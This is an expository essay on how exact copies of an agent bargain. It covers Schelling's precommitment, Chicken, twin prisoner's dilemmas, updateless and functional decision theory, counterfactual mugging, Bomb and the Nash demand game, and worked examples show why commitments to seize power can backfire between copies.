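# Bargaining among copies of one agent: logical decision theory and why precommitting to acquire power can backfire

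## The problem and the ideas it rests on

Decision theory studies how an agent should choose when it is unsure what will follow, and game theory studies choices whose results depend on what other agents choose. Between the two lies a question about agents that have to bargain with copies of themselves. Suppose someone takes an agent, for instance a computer program that manages its own affairs, copies it exactly, and starts the two copies on separate machines. One wakes with 80 units of some useful resource and the other with 20. A further 100 units sit in a common store, which stays locked until the two agree how to divide it. Each copy wants as much as it can get for itself and has no concern for how the other fares. (The case and its numbers are an invented illustration and come from no published source.)

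Each copy may be tempted to commit irreversibly in advance to accepting no less than 90 units of the store. If the other copy learns of this in time, it can only choose between 10 units and none, and it will presumably take the 10. The copy with 80 units could go further and commit to wrecking the other's 20 if the other refuses. But the other copy reasons the same way, so it can also commit to at least 90. If both do, no division satisfies them and the store stays locked.

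The claim is that this result extends beyond the example. If one copy finds a reason to commit early in order to gain power over the others, the others find the same reason, so the commitment tends to leave the agent worse off, as judged before it knows which copy it will be. The argument has no canonical statement, and its parts are spread across forum posts on decision theory and work in moral philosophy and game theory. It may fail for some utility functions (the numbers that record how much an agent values each outcome), for agents that are only partly alike, and for agents that disagree about which probabilities to start from.

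### Terms for a bargain between copies

A *policy* is a rule that fixes what an agent does for each thing it might observe. An example is "On waking with 80 units, demand 90 of the store; on waking with 20, accept 10." A *copy* is another agent that runs the same decision procedure, though it may receive different observations. Its *role* is the position it is in, such as the richer or the poorer party. *Self-regarding preferences* are a copy's preferences about what happens to itself. Exact copying does not reconcile these preferences, because both copies want "more for me" but "me" refers to a different party in each.

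The *disagreement point* is what each party gets if bargaining fails, in this case 80 and 20 units with the store still locked. It gives a rough way to tell an offer from a threat. If the richer copy proposes to take 60 units of the store and leave 40, the poorer copy can refuse and still have its 20. If the richer copy threatens to destroy those 20 units unless it gets 90 of the store, refusing leaves the poorer copy with nothing. *Coercion* means getting a larger share by making the other party worse off than its disagreement point, or threatening to, if it refuses. Demanding 90 units and otherwise walking away is a hard bargain, but it is not coercion in this sense, because the poorer copy keeps its 20 units if it refuses.

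Philosophers disagree about where to draw that line. According to *Coercive Wage Offers*, twentieth-century scholarship mostly tied coercion to threats and held that offers cannot coerce, which prompted some writers to defend the possibility of coercive offers. The answer depends largely on the baseline for "worse off". Robert Nozick compared a proposal with what would have happened in the normal course of events. According to the teaching handout *Coercion* (2026), Harry Frankfurt thought that baseline too unstable, because a merchant who raises his prices leaves his customers worse off than before but is only making them a poorer offer. Two copies that have just woken may have no normal course of events to use as a baseline, which is a reason to measure from the disagreement point, but also to expect disputes about where that point lies.

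In game theory, a *Nash equilibrium* is a set of strategies, one for each player, such that no player could do better by changing its strategy while the others keep theirs. John Nash suggested it in 1951 as a general solution concept for games, as Myerson (2009) recalls in *Learning from Schelling's Strategy of Conflict*.

### Schelling and the power to bind oneself

The intuition that committing early gives a bargainer an advantage comes mainly from the economist Thomas Schelling. In *An Essay on Bargaining*, Schelling (1956) examined the part of bargaining in which one side's gain is the other's loss, leaving aside the search for deals that help both. There, he wrote, "the power to constrain an adversary may depend on the power to bind oneself". Schelling later recalled, in *Bargaining as Binding Oneself*, that he had the idea as a graduate student while reading reviews of the founding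 text of game theory rather than the book itself.

His example is the sale of a house. The buyer values the house at $20,000 and would like to pay $16,000, but the seller knows the buyer would pay more, so has little reason to take his insistence on $16,000 seriously. The buyer then makes an enforceable bet with a third person that he will pay no more than $16,000, with $5,000 forfeited if he does. Any higher price would now cost him more than $21,000 in total, which is more than the house is worth to him. The seller can take $16,000 or lose the sale. The buyer has gained by making his own options worse. This is called *precommitment*, which means binding oneself now to a later act and so closing off the alternatives.

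Threats work by the same mechanism, but in the kind that interested Schelling, the threatener does not want to carry out the threat, either before the event or after it, because doing so would hurt both sides. He may still want to bind himself to do it, since a threat that succeeds never has to be carried out. For example, if one driver speeds up so that he cannot stop, and the other realises it, the other has to yield.

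Game theorists call this situation Chicken. Two drivers head towards each other; whoever swerves loses face, and if neither swerves they crash. If they do not randomise, the game has two Nash equilibria. In each, one driver swerves and the other drives straight, and each driver prefers the equilibrium in which the other swerves. A driver can secure the outcome he prefers by visibly ripping out his steering wheel and throwing it from the window, as one reader suggested in the discussion under *Thomas C. Schelling's "Strategy of Conflict"*, a post on the forum LessWrong. Another reader added that it helps to do this first, because the second driver to rip out his wheel is in a very different position.

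The same post has a gentler case. Two people parachute into unknown mountains, each knowing only his own position, and must meet to collect a prize. One deliberately breaks his radio's receiver, so he can announce where he is but cannot hear any counter-proposal. He sits on his hill while the other spends two days climbing to him. A commenter asked what happens if both have read Schelling. The reply was that the game becomes Chicken and each should break his radio with a certain probability, which means that both radios sometimes end up broken.

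Schelling saw this limit. He imagined a culture in which saying "cross my heart" is absolutely binding, so whoever makes the first firm offer wins. Then he made the parties bargain by letter, with each oath binding on signature but unknown to the other side until it arrives. Both may sign oaths to incompatible prices, in which case there is no sale. Schelling treated this as a risk, with each party having to estimate how likely the other was to have signed already. Two copies that have seen the same things and cannot randomize independently have nothing to estimate, because if one signs, so does the other.

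### Four ways to choose against a copy

That last step assumes that an agent should treat its copy's choice as changing with its own. Decision theorists disagree about this, and the standard test is a prisoner's dilemma against a twin. *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) uses a version in which an agent and her perfect psychological twin sit in separate rooms and cannot communicate. Each knows that the other reasons exactly as she does. The dollar payoffs stand for how much each outcome is worth to her.

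| | Twin cooperates | Twin defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent cooperates** | agent $1,000,000; twin $1,000,000 | agent $0; twin $1,001,000 |
| **Agent defects** | agent $1,001,000; twin $0 | agent $1,000; twin $1,000 |

Under *causal decision theory*, an agent chooses the act with the best expected causal effects. Nothing she does in her room affects her twin, so she treats her twin's choice as settled, with a fixed probability *p* of cooperation. Her expected payoff in dollars is then 1,000,000*p* if she cooperates and 1,000,000*p* + 1,000 if she defects, so defecting is better by $1,000 whatever *p* is. Her twin reasons the same way, so both defect and leave with $1,000 each. Soares and Fallenstein (2014) run the same calculation with smaller payoffs in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* and get 2*p* for cooperating and 2*p* + 1 for defecting.

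*Evidential decision theory* tells an agent to choose the act that would be the best news about the outcome. Both theories multiply the value of each outcome by a probability and add up the results, but they use different probabilities. Arbital's *Introduction to Logical Decision Theory for Analytic Philosophers* illustrates the difference with two sentences about the Kennedy assassination. "If Oswald didn't shoot Kennedy, somebody else did" is plainly true, given that someone shot him. "If Oswald hadn't shot Kennedy, somebody else would have" is a much stronger claim, and probably false. An evidential agent uses conditionals of the first sort. She cooperates because learning that she had cooperated would tell her that her twin had too, which is worth $1,000,000, while learning that she had defected would be worth only $1,000.

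*Logical decision theory* is a family of theories on which an agent chooses as if setting the output of its decision procedure everywhere that procedure is run. Yudkowsky and Soares compare an agent and a predictor's accurate model of her to two calculators on opposite sides of the globe, and the comparison also fits the twins. If both calculators are computing 6288 + 1048, neither causes the other to show 7336, but nobody would imagine the sum having one answer here and another there. *Linked choices* are choices that match in this way because they are outputs of the same procedure, without either causing the other. The logical agent compares the $1,000,000 she would get if the procedure both twins run output "cooperate" with the $1,000 she would get if it output "defect", and she cooperates.

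So evidential and logical agents agree about the twin, but they disagree in another case. Suppose a lesion both gives people a taste for smoking and causes cancer, while smoking itself is harmless. On the usual reading, an evidential agent refuses to smoke because smoking would be evidence that she has the lesion, though Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge that some versions of evidential theory avoid this result. A logical agent smokes, because the lesion is not running her decision procedure and so nothing about the lesion depends on the procedure's output.

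The family includes updateless decision theory, which Wei Dai proposed in 2009; timeless decision theory, which Eliezer Yudkowsky set out in 2010; and functional decision theory, which Yudkowsky and Nate Soares introduced in 2017. Timeless decision theory adds logical facts, such as what a given procedure outputs, to an ordinary model of causes and effects. An *updateless* agent chooses the policy that looks best from its prior, meaning the probabilities it held before it observed anything, and follows that policy whatever it later observes. According to Arbital, functional decision theory is also updateless because it selects whole policies instead of single acts. The opening case, where one copy has seen 80 units and the other 20, can illustrate what updatelessness adds, but the twin's dilemma can't because both twins see the same thing.

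Soares and Fallenstein reject defecting against one's twin, but they cite Allan Gibbard and William Harper, David Lewis and James Joyce among those who consider it rational even against a perfect copy. A recent defence of causal reasoning, *When to take one box, when to take two* (2026), denies that the poor joint result counts against defecting. Its players, Alice and Sue, come from the same population and may share traits, such as education, that push both towards the same choice, so Alice's cooperation raises her estimate that Sue will cooperate. The paper argues that people feel drawn to evidential reasoning when they are unsure what is driving their decision, and that with more detailed causal knowledge they would see that the causal theory applies.

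This seems persuasive for two people with similar schooling, but less so for two runs of one program, because what they share is the deliberation itself and there may be no further hidden cause for the agent to discover. Soares and Fallenstein add that the right choice for a programmer depends on when the programmer intervenes. A programmer who can alter one copy after the copying, but before it acts, should make it defect, because the alteration breaks the link between the copies and won't change what the other does. A programmer who is writing the procedure that both copies will run should make it cooperate. The definition of Nash equilibrium matches the first programmer's situation, since it varies one player's strategy and holds the other's fixed. That is why mutual defection is the only equilibrium of the table, and also why a logical agent does not think the equilibrium settles how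 to play against a copy.

### Why the copies' interests must differ

The dilemma depends on each twin caring about her own money. Suppose instead that both want to maximize the total paid out. If the other twin cooperates, cooperating brings a total of $2,000,000 and defecting brings $1,001,000. If the other defects, the totals are $1,001,000 and $2,000. Cooperating gives the larger total in both cases, so a causal agent cooperates, as the other agents do. The change in what the twins want removes the dilemma, even though the payments and the twins' similarity stay the same.

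The same change removes the conflict in the opening case. Two copies whose only aim was to eradicate a disease would not mind which of them held the 80 units, as long as both would spend them equally well. They might still have to work out who should do which job, and each might know things the other did not. But neither would gain anything by taking units from the other just to have them, and a copy that carried out a threat to destroy the other's units would set back its own goal.

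## When copies' choices are linked, and what updatelessness adds

In the twin's dilemma, a logical agent needs only the link between its own choice and its copy's. When the copies wake with 80 and 20 units instead, each can be sure that it would do what the other does if it had woken with the other's units. But the richer copy can't infer from this what the poorer one will do now, because the poorer one faces a different problem.

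People often conflate linkage and updatelessness. Linkage means that a copy in the same situation does what the agent does, while updatelessness means that the agent also chooses for the situations it turned out not to be in. An agent can have one without the other. For example, an ordinary evidential agent takes account of linkage when she cooperates with her twin, but she gives no weight to other situations once she learns which one she is in. Elias Schmied, in *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as "commitment theory"*, separates the question of how an agent works out what would follow from its choice, where causal and evidential theories differ, from the question of whether it updates before choosing. The post *the entangled dimensions of decision theory* also treats choices before and after new information as a separate dimension, but points to theorems that rule out some combinations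 of positions.

### How a link between choices works

*Anthropic decision theory for self-locating beliefs* (Armstrong, 2017) defines a linking between two agents' decisions as a restriction on the joint decisions they could reach. Examples are "we will both do the same" and "we will do opposite things". A linking is self-confirming if, when both agents believe it, they reach decisions that make it true.

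In the twin's dilemma, if both twins believe they will choose alike, both cooperate, so the belief comes true. If both believe they will choose differently, each expects to get nothing by cooperating and $1,001,000 by defecting, so both defect and the belief turns out false.

Armstrong adds that causal agents can also be seen as accepting a self-confirming linking, in which the other party maximises its utility as if the two decided independently. So more than one way of playing can be self-confirming. Exact copies are guaranteed to decide alike because they share a procedure, whether or not they believe it will have that effect, but copies that are only partly alike lack that guarantee.

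### Choosing a policy from the prior

An updateless agent chooses the policy π that makes this sum largest:

Σ_w P(w) · U(w, π)

Here *w* ranges over the possible worlds, P(w) is the prior probability of a world, and U(w, π) is the value of the outcome in that world if the agent follows π. The post *SUDT* presents the rule as a toy theory called simple updateless decision theory. The theory lists the situations in which the agent might have to act and the actions available in each.

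An agent that updates instead replaces P(w) with P(w | o), the probability of the world given its observation *o*, and chooses the act *a* with the largest Σ_w P(w | o) · U(w, a). Worlds in which it would have observed something else drop out of the sum.

An updateless agent still uses evidence, because its policy can give a different answer for each history of observations. Wei Dai's *Towards a New Decision Theory*, the 2009 post that introduced the approach, gives the example of an urn with five red and five white balls, drawn without replacement. Before each draw, the agent states a probability that the next ball will be red, and it scores better the more probability it gave to the colour that comes up. The policy with the best average score, over all the orders in which the balls might come out, is to state the proportion of red among the remaining balls. After one red ball this is 4/9,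 the same probability an agent would reach by updating.

The two methods give different advice when what an agent would do in one situation affects what happens in another. The standard example is Vladimir Nesov's counterfactual mugging. A reliable predictor tosses a fair coin. If it lands tails, the predictor asks the agent for $100. If it lands heads, the predictor gives the agent $10,000, provided it predicted that the agent would have paid on tails. The coin has landed tails, and the agent must decide whether to pay.

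| Policy | Heads (probability ½) | Tails (probability ½) | Ex ante value |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Pay when asked** | +$10,000 | −$100 | $4,950 |
| **Refuse when asked** | $0 | $0 | $0 |

An agent that has updated on tails compares losing $100 with losing nothing, and refuses. An updateless agent compares the policies and pays, because ½ × 10,000 − ½ × 100 = 4,950. The predictor needn't be very good. If it is right with the same probability whichever policy the agent has, paying is the better policy as soon as that probability exceeds 50.5 per cent. (The threshold is a reconstruction from the payoffs. Wei Dai requires only that paying should make the favourable prediction sufficiently more likely.)

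The agent's choice is linked to the prediction of it in this case too, but that link alone is not enough to make her pay. An evidential agent who has already seen tails keeps her $100, because finding that she had paid would tell her nothing good.

Linkage combined with updating can make agents choose badly even when they all want the same thing. *SUDT* discusses a case that a forum user called Psy-Kosh devised. An organiser puts a million people in separate rooms and tosses a coin that lands heads one time in a thousand. If it lands heads, he asks all of them to answer H or T, and everyone gets a good outcome only if they all answer H. If it lands tails, he asks one person, picked at random, and everyone gets the good outcome only if that person answers T.

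Someone who hears the question should become nearly certain that the coin landed heads. Heads was initially unlikely, but she was a million times more likely to hear the question on heads than on tails, so the odds are now about 1,000 to 1 in favour of heads. If she also assumes that everyone who reasons as she does will answer alike, answering H looks best. Yet if everyone answers H, the probability of the good outcome is 1/1,000, compared with 999/1,000 if everyone answers T. Her mistake is a kind of double counting, because she favours heads on the grounds that so many people hear the question there, and then credits her own choice with all of their answers. An agent that treats its copies' choices as linked to its own therefore has a reason to be updateless as well.

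### From single acts to whole policies

In Wei Dai's first version, the agent received an input, worked out what would follow if its procedure returned each possible output on that input, and returned the best output. It did not choose π as a whole. LessWrong's reference entry on *updateless decision theory* describes this version as the usual expected value with the observations left out, so the agent does what it would have liked to commit to beforehand.

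In February 2010 Wei Dai described a case where this goes wrong. Two copies of an agent see different labels, 1 and 2, and each must answer A or B without communicating. The copies have no conflict of interest, since both get paid if their answers differ and neither does if they match.

When the copy that sees label 1 chooses act by act, its payoff from answering A depends on how its procedure answers label 2, which it has not settled. If it expects the procedure to treat the two labels alike, both answers look worthless. If it has no expectation, they look equally good, and whatever breaks the tie for label 1 is likely to break it the same way for label 2, in which case both copies answer A and go unpaid.

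An agent that chooses whole policies compares four of them: A on both labels, B on both, A on 1 with B on 2, and B on 1 with A on 2. The last two tie because both win the payment. The copies run the same procedure, so any fixed tie-breaking rule, such as alphabetical order, leads them to the same policy. Each copy then looks at its label and gives the answer the policy assigns to it.

An act-by-act agent could also succeed if it started out believing that its procedure answers B to label 2. But then the coordination would come entirely from that belief, and the theory doesn't explain how the agent got it.

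This changes what an agent can infer from having a copy. Copies with different observations share a policy, but the policy may assign them different acts. So the copies with 80 and 20 units can follow a policy that treats the two roles very unequally, such as "on 80, demand 90 of the store; on 20, accept 10". To judge whether that policy is good, the agent needs a way to count what each copy gets.

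### Whose payoff the sum counts

The function U(w, π) ranks whole worlds and has no term for which copy is "me". This doesn't matter in the two-label case, because the copies win or lose together, but it does matter for self-regarding copies.

A reader of *SUDT* raised the problem by imagining someone who cares about the world he inhabits but not about worlds he knows he is not in. In counterfactual mugging, this person refuses to pay, and the updateless formula, given his preferences, also recommends refusing. The post's author accepted this, reasoning that a decision theory takes an agent's values as given, but doubted that redefining values in this way could reproduce updating in every case. When a choice determines whether the agent exists, the redefined values must assign a number to not existing, which has no counterpart in updating.

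In the same discussion, Wei Dai called updateless theory incompatible with selfishness. When someone copies an updateless agent, both copies inherit the same ranking of worlds, so they agree on how much copy 1 matters relative to copy 2, whereas each copy of a typical selfish human would care more about itself. Wei Dai was no longer sure that updateless theory handled counterfactual mugging correctly.

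This is a difficulty for any argument about self-regarding copies. One way around it is to define U as a weighted sum of the copies' separate interests, U(w, π) = Σ_i λ_i · u_i(w, π), where u_i is what copy *i* gets for itself and λ_i is its weight. (The notation is a reconstruction.) Weighting the copies equally amounts to judging a policy as if one were equally likely to be any of them.

The formula does not determine those weights. Suppose one policy gives the richer copy 90 units of the store and the poorer copy 10, while another gives them 50 each. If value is proportional to units, the equal policy is worth 50 whatever the weights are. The unequal policy is worth 50 if the weights are equal, 70 if the richer role has a weight of ¾, and 30 if the poorer role has a weight of ¾. A copy that learned it was the richer one and then moved all the weight to that role would have updated through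 its utility function.

Deciding that the copies are selfish does not settle the weights either. Armstrong shows this with a variant of the Sleeping Beauty problem, a puzzle about what to believe when you can't tell which of several awakenings you are in. Someone tosses a fair coin. On heads, they create either Sleeping Beauty or Snow White, with equal probability. On tails, they create both, as identical people in identical rooms. Each person created may pay £*x* for a coupon that pays £1 if the coin landed tails. They can't tell their situations apart, so they all buy or none does. The table shows how Sleeping Beauty would value buying under four kinds of concern.

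| World and prior probability | Total for everyone | Average per person | Physically selfish | Psychologically selfish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heads, only Sleeping Beauty exists (¼) | −x | −x | −x | −x |
| Heads, only Snow White exists (¼) | −x | −x | 0 | −x |
| Tails, both exist (½) | 2 − 2x | 1 − x | 1 − x | 1 − x |
| **Buys at any price below** | £2/3 | £1/2 | £2/3 | £1/2 |

The physically selfish agent cares about one particular body, so she gives no weight to a world that contains only Snow White. The psychologically selfish agent cares about whichever person exists on heads, because that person would be just like her. On tails, neither agent cares about the other copy. Yet at a price of 60 pence, the physically selfish agent buys the coupon and the psychologically selfish agent does not. Armstrong concludes that selfishness is not a stable concept, and that agents able to change how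 they define it will have a motive to do so.

His argument also has weaker support for selfish copies than for agents with shared goals. For agents with shared goals, he relies on the principle that an agent can commit herself to a future decision. That principle does not cover selfish copies, because each wants gains for herself and not for the other. For them he assumes that agents should decide alike in any two problems with the same possible linked decisions and the same utilities. He grants that a causal theorist could object to this assumption, and suggests treating it as a deal that every selfish agent would like to see adopted. He leaves open how agents in unequal positions, such as the copies with 80 and 20 units, should divide the gains from cooperation, and writes that his theory is incomplete without a fair, or at least an agreed, method.

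### What counts as the same situation

The post *Identifiability Problem for Superrational Decision Theories* uses two small games to describe a difficulty with linked choices. Superrationality is Douglas Hofstadter's name for reasoning in which players in symmetrical positions assume they will choose alike, then pick whatever is best for them on that assumption.

In the first game, two exact copies each say "heads" or "tails", and each gets one unit of utility if they match. Copies always match, so they always win. In the second game, each gets one unit if they differ. If the copies choose deterministically, they never differ. Their best option is to choose at random, which wins half the time. If their random-number generators also give identical results, they lose every time.

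Yet the second game is just the first with one player's "heads" and "tails" labels swapped. Classical game theorists regard such a renaming as irrelevant to how anyone should play, but for the copies it can decide whether they always win or always lose. "The same situation" therefore has to mean the same even in the symbols the procedure takes in and gives out, which a payoff table doesn't record. The post's author thinks that the reasoning is correct in both games, that nothing can repair the discrepancy, and that we should instead revise our hope that logical decision theories will lead to a neater game theory than the classical one.

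One reader replied that players who can see their own numbers can coordinate, with player 1 saying "heads" and player 2 "tails", much as Wei Dai's copies use their labels. The author answered that if the players see different numbers, the twins in the prisoner's dilemma need not play alike either. In bargaining, the copies with 80 and 20 units can easily tell their roles apart, so they can coordinate on unequal policies, but one can also make a demand that the other doesn't. They still share one policy for both roles, but the agent has to choose whether that policy treats the roles alike, because being copies doesn't determine this.

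Copies that see exactly the same thing can sometimes break the symmetry by tossing coins. A reader familiar with distributed computing, where many processes run identical code, described the usual method. Each copy tosses a coin *n* times to make an *n*-digit binary number, and the copies exchange numbers. If the numbers differ, the copy with the smaller number gives one answer and the copy with the larger number gives the other. The numbers match with probability 1/2ⁿ, so with ten tosses the method works in 1,023 cases out of 1,024.

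The method needs independent coin tosses and a channel for exchanging the numbers. The post's author objected that perfect copies in identical surroundings would get the same tosses, and that each would receive only the message it had just sent. That is right about the idealised case, but two real machines will usually differ in something, such as electrical noise, that could serve as a coin. A shared signal from outside can also work. In Chicken, a traffic light could show green to one driver and red to the other, with each equally likely to get green.

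### Keeping to a policy after its point has passed

Wolfgang Schwarz's *On Functional Decision Theory* argues that it is irrational for an agent to follow the policy that was best from her prior when she is in the one situation where doing so harms her and brings no benefit. Schwarz, a philosopher, had refereed Yudkowsky and Soares's paper for a journal. In his example, someone has done something that would ruin her if it came out, and she can keep it secret by paying a blackmailer $1, once. An agent who follows functional decision theory refuses, because a blackmailer who could foresee a refusal would probably have left her alone. Schwarz stipulates that the blackmailer is extremely reliable but can err, and that the victim will never be in a similar position again. He considers it obvious that she should pay, because the blackmail has already happened and she can no longer choose to be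 someone who wasn't blackmailed. He admits that neither side can prove its judgement from neutral premises.

Schwarz also questions whether agents who refuse to pay blackmailers do better. Among people already being blackmailed, those who pay do far better. Refusers may do well over a lifetime because fewer people try to blackmail them, but this depends on their surroundings, since someone might set out to punish agents who follow functional decision theory.

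In another of his cases, a man is deciding whether to have children, which he knows would make him miserable. He has reason to believe that his father faced the same choice and followed the same decision theory as he does. If the theory had recommended against children, he would probably not exist, and he prefers a miserable existence to none. So he has children and is miserable. His decision gives weight to the possibility that he doesn't exist, which he knows to be false.

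A commenter replied that if the blackmailer predicts perfectly, an agent who refuses never meets him, and so never suffers the loss. Schwarz answered that he had fallible predictors in mind. He thinks a theory is better tested by how well it does across a wide range of decision problems, however those problems came about, and that selfish causal agents generally do better on that test than selfish followers of functional decision theory. The dispute depends on which test is used. An updateless agent scores its policies by a prior over the situations it might get into. Good results by that measure give no reason to adopt updatelessness if one thinks an agent should take its situation as given.

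He suggests another way to design agents that resist blackmail, which is to change what they care about. A causal agent with enough pride would rather be ruined than give in. That might well satisfy an engineer, but it changes the agent's preferences, so it does not settle what purely self-regarding copies should do.

William MacAskill's *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* contains the best-known case of this kind, called Bomb. An agent must take one of two open boxes. She can see a live bomb in Left, which will burn her to death if she takes that box. Taking Right costs $100. A predictor, now long dead, put the bomb in Left only if it predicted that she would take Right. It erred once in a trillion trillion times. She is the last person in the universe, so her choice can't affect her reputation or any later prediction. Under functional decision theory, she should take Left and burn.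 MacAskill objects that this violates a principle he calls Guaranteed Payoffs, under which an agent who is certain of each option's outcome should choose the better one.

From the prior, though, an agent whose policy is to take Right when she sees a bomb is almost sure to lose $100. An agent whose policy is to take Left almost always finds it empty and pays nothing, but has a one in 10²⁴ chance of burning to death. Taking Left is the better policy unless avoiding that death is worth more than $10²⁶ to her (a reconstructed figure). Some defenders add that in MacAskill's version the predictor works by simulating the agent, so whoever sees the bomb may be the simulation, and its choice may save the real person $100. Schmied considers the simulation unnecessary and drops it from his reworded version. Without it, the agent knows that she is the unlucky exception, so she can no longer argue that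 she may be the simulation.

Philosophers had discussed the underlying question before functional decision theory had a name. In *Binding and Its Consequences*, Meacham (2009) considers a case from Frank Arntzenius, Adam Elga and John Hawthorne. Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many pieces (a half, a quarter, an eighth and so on) and offers them to Eve one at a time, faster and faster, finishing within two minutes. Each piece is worth its size to her, but if she accepts infinitely many, she is expelled from Eden, a loss of 10. Whatever she does about the other pieces, accepting the one in front of her leaves her better off, so she accepts them all and ends up with −9. If she could have bound herself to stop after the first hundred, she would have had almost the whole apple and stayed in Eden.

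Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne blame Eve's inability to bind herself rather than the theory she follows. Meacham replies that if Eve could bind herself, she would have extra options and so face a different problem, and her success there wouldn't excuse the theory's advice in the original. He describes a rule he calls committal decision theory, under which an agent does what she would have bound herself to do at the outset, judged by her initial probabilities and utilities. The rule has the same form as the updateless sum, with the initial probabilities in place of P(w), and the agent need not have made any actual commitment or have any special willpower.

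A critic might ask why it is reasonable for her to act on her initial beliefs instead of her present ones. Meacham replies that if "reasonable" means whatever the standard theory prescribes, the question assumes its own answer. If the critic is asking why anyone should accept committal theory, Meacham's answer is that it gives the intuitively right results in cases such as Eve's. That second answer helps less with Bomb, where many people's intuitions go the other way. Meacham concedes that his rule also has odd results. It would send an alcoholic to a bar because going and not drinking is the best strategy, even if she expects to drink once there. It is also unclear whether the initial beliefs that count are an agent's actual first ones or those she ought to have had before any evidence.

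Committal theory comes in causal and evidential versions, so binding and linkage are separate questions. On the causal version, an agent who thinks her twin's behaviour is independent of her own would have bound herself to defect. But if a causal agent could bind herself before the copying and cared equally about both of her successors, she would bind them to cooperate, because her commitment would cause both of their actions. Armstrong similarly notes that a common ancestor of two agents would want both to accept any arrangement that made them cooperate. So two copies who disagree about a division can ask what their original would have committed them to before anyone knew which of them would wake with 80 units.

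Schmied proposes to drop the word "rational" from the dispute. Nearly everyone agrees that it is good to precommit against blackmail if one can do so in time. He invites readers to make a general commitment, in advance, to act in whatever way it would have been good to precommit to. Someone who has made this commitment takes Left in Bomb to honor it, and she can admit that the act is terrible for her now. On this reading, decision theory is about which choices are rational, while how people should bind their future selves is a question for "commitment theory". The practical advice is the same as before, but it doesn't require claiming that the agent is changing the past.

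This framing works quite well as a way to avoid a verbal quarrel, but it doesn't answer Schwarz, who can agree that making the commitment is wise and still deny that keeping it is rational. Wei Dai objected in the comments that it gives up the meaning of "rational" too early, before anyone has ruled out a theory on which agents always do the rational thing. Schmied himself writes in a footnote that he thinks the framing ultimately fails, because nobody can avoid the metaphysical questions about what an agent's choice determines.

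The framing also doesn't settle which commitments would have been good to make. In a $10 ultimatum game, one player proposes a split, and both get nothing if the other rejects it. One reader asked whether he had just precommitted to demanding $9 in every such game, and guessed that doing so would have been good. He may be right if his opponent gives way to firm demands. But a copy of him would have made the same commitment, and if both insist on $9 of the $10, both get nothing.

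## Which bargains copies can reach

In the *Nash demand game*, both players have the same role, unlike in the ultimatum game, where one player moves first. They have 10 units to divide, and each names a demand without seeing the other's. If the demands add up to 10 or less, both players get what they asked for; otherwise, both get nothing.

Suppose one player demands 7 and the other 3. Neither can gain by changing its demand alone, because asking for less gets it less, and asking for more takes the total above 10 and gets it nothing. The same is true of 5 and 5, 9 and 1, and every other pair of demands that adds up to exactly 10, so all of these are Nash equilibria. Both players demanding all 10 units is also an equilibrium, because neither can get anything while the other demands everything. Equilibrium alone therefore doesn't determine how the players split the 10 units.

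Two copies in identical positions can reach fewer bargains. If they see the same things and can't randomise, they make the same demand. Any demand up to 5 succeeds and any higher demand fails, so their best demand is 5 each. Randomising wouldn't help, because any policy they share gives them equal expected payoffs. Their payoffs never add up to more than 10, so neither copy can expect more than 5, assuming value is proportional to units. The copies arrive at the equal split because their demands are linked, even if they have no sense of fairness.

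### Chicken between copies

Copies lose nothing by acting alike in the demand game, but they do in Chicken. Suppose each driver gets 2 if both swerve and 0 if they crash. If only one swerves, the driver who goes straight gets 5 and the other gets 1. These payoffs are invented, and the calculations that follow are a reconstruction by standard methods. The drivers can reach the largest total, 6, only by acting differently, which is hard for identical copies to arrange. Copies that can't randomise will both swerve and get 2 each.

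The ordinary analysis uses a Nash equilibrium in which both drivers go straight with the same probability *q*. A driver who takes the other's *q* as given expects 2(1 − q) + 1q = 2 − q from swerving and 5(1 − q) from going straight. Randomising makes sense only if these are equal, so 2 − q = 5 − 5q, which gives q = 3/4. Each driver then expects 1.25, and they crash nine times in sixteen. Both would be better off if both always swerved. The calculation assumes that each driver treats the other's probability as fixed and that the two randomise independently.

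Linked copies can drop the first assumption. If their shared policy is to go straight with probability *q*, they both swerve with probability (1 − q)². A given copy goes straight alone with probability q(1 − q), and it swerves alone with the same probability. Each copy therefore expects

V(q) = 2(1 − q)² + (5 + 1)q(1 − q) = 2 + 2q − 4q²

Each copy's expected payoff is largest at q = 1/4, where its slope, 2 − 8q, is zero. Each then expects 2.25, and they crash one time in sixteen. The copies' choices of probability are linked, but their coin results are independent. A commenter on Yudkowsky's 2009 post *Timeless Decision Theory* stressed this distinction, noting that a proof that two strategies are identical doesn't show that the resulting behaviour will be. If the coin results were linked too, the copies would always act alike, and their best option would be to swerve and get 2 each.

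The copies do better still with a coin that both can see. On heads the first copy goes straight and the second swerves, and on tails they do the reverse. Each expects ½ × 5 + ½ × 1 = 3, and no arrangement that treats them alike can give them more, because their total never exceeds 6. The copies need to see the same coin and to know which of them is "the first". They don't need linked choices, because causal agents would follow the coin too. A copy assigned to swerve expects the other to go straight, so it gets 1 by swerving and 0 by going straight. A copy assigned to go straight expects the other to swerve, so it gets 5 by going straight and 2 by swerving.

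| Arrangement | Chance that each goes straight | Chance of a crash | Expected payoff for each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Symmetric Nash equilibrium | 3/4 | 9/16 | 1.25 |
| Both always swerve | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Best shared policy, independent coins | 1/4 | 1/16 | 2.25 |
| Shared coin | 1/2 | 0 | 3 |

The policy worth 2.25 is not a Nash equilibrium. Against an opponent who goes straight a quarter of the time, going straight yields 5 × ¾ = 3.75, while swerving yields 1.75. A causal agent would therefore go straight every time, and two copies that reasoned this way would crash.

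The two analyses disagree because the test for a Nash equilibrium counts only the gain to the driver who changes his probability of going straight. If one driver alone raises it from 25 to 26 per cent, he gains 0.02 and the other loses 0.02. When linked copies raise the probability, both do it, so each copy's gain from its own change is cancelled by its loss from the other's. Going straight a quarter of the time is sensible only as long as the link holds. Against a stranger who goes straight a quarter of the time whatever one does, this policy yields 1.5 units less than always going straight.

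### When the copies share one payoff

The two analyses agree if all the players receive the same payoff. Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues (2022) proved in *For Learning in Symmetric Teams, Local Optima are Global Nash Equilibria* that in such games, a shared policy is a Nash equilibrium if no small change to it would improve the payoff.

The proof supposes the opposite, that one player could gain by switching to another action. If every player in an equivalent position shifts a tiny amount of probability towards that action, then as the shift gets smaller, the chance that exactly one player switches becomes far larger than the chance that several do. When only one switches, everybody gains, because the payoff is common. A small change would therefore improve the shared policy, which contradicts the starting assumption that no small change could. The argument fails in Chicken because one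 player's gain there is not a gain for everybody.

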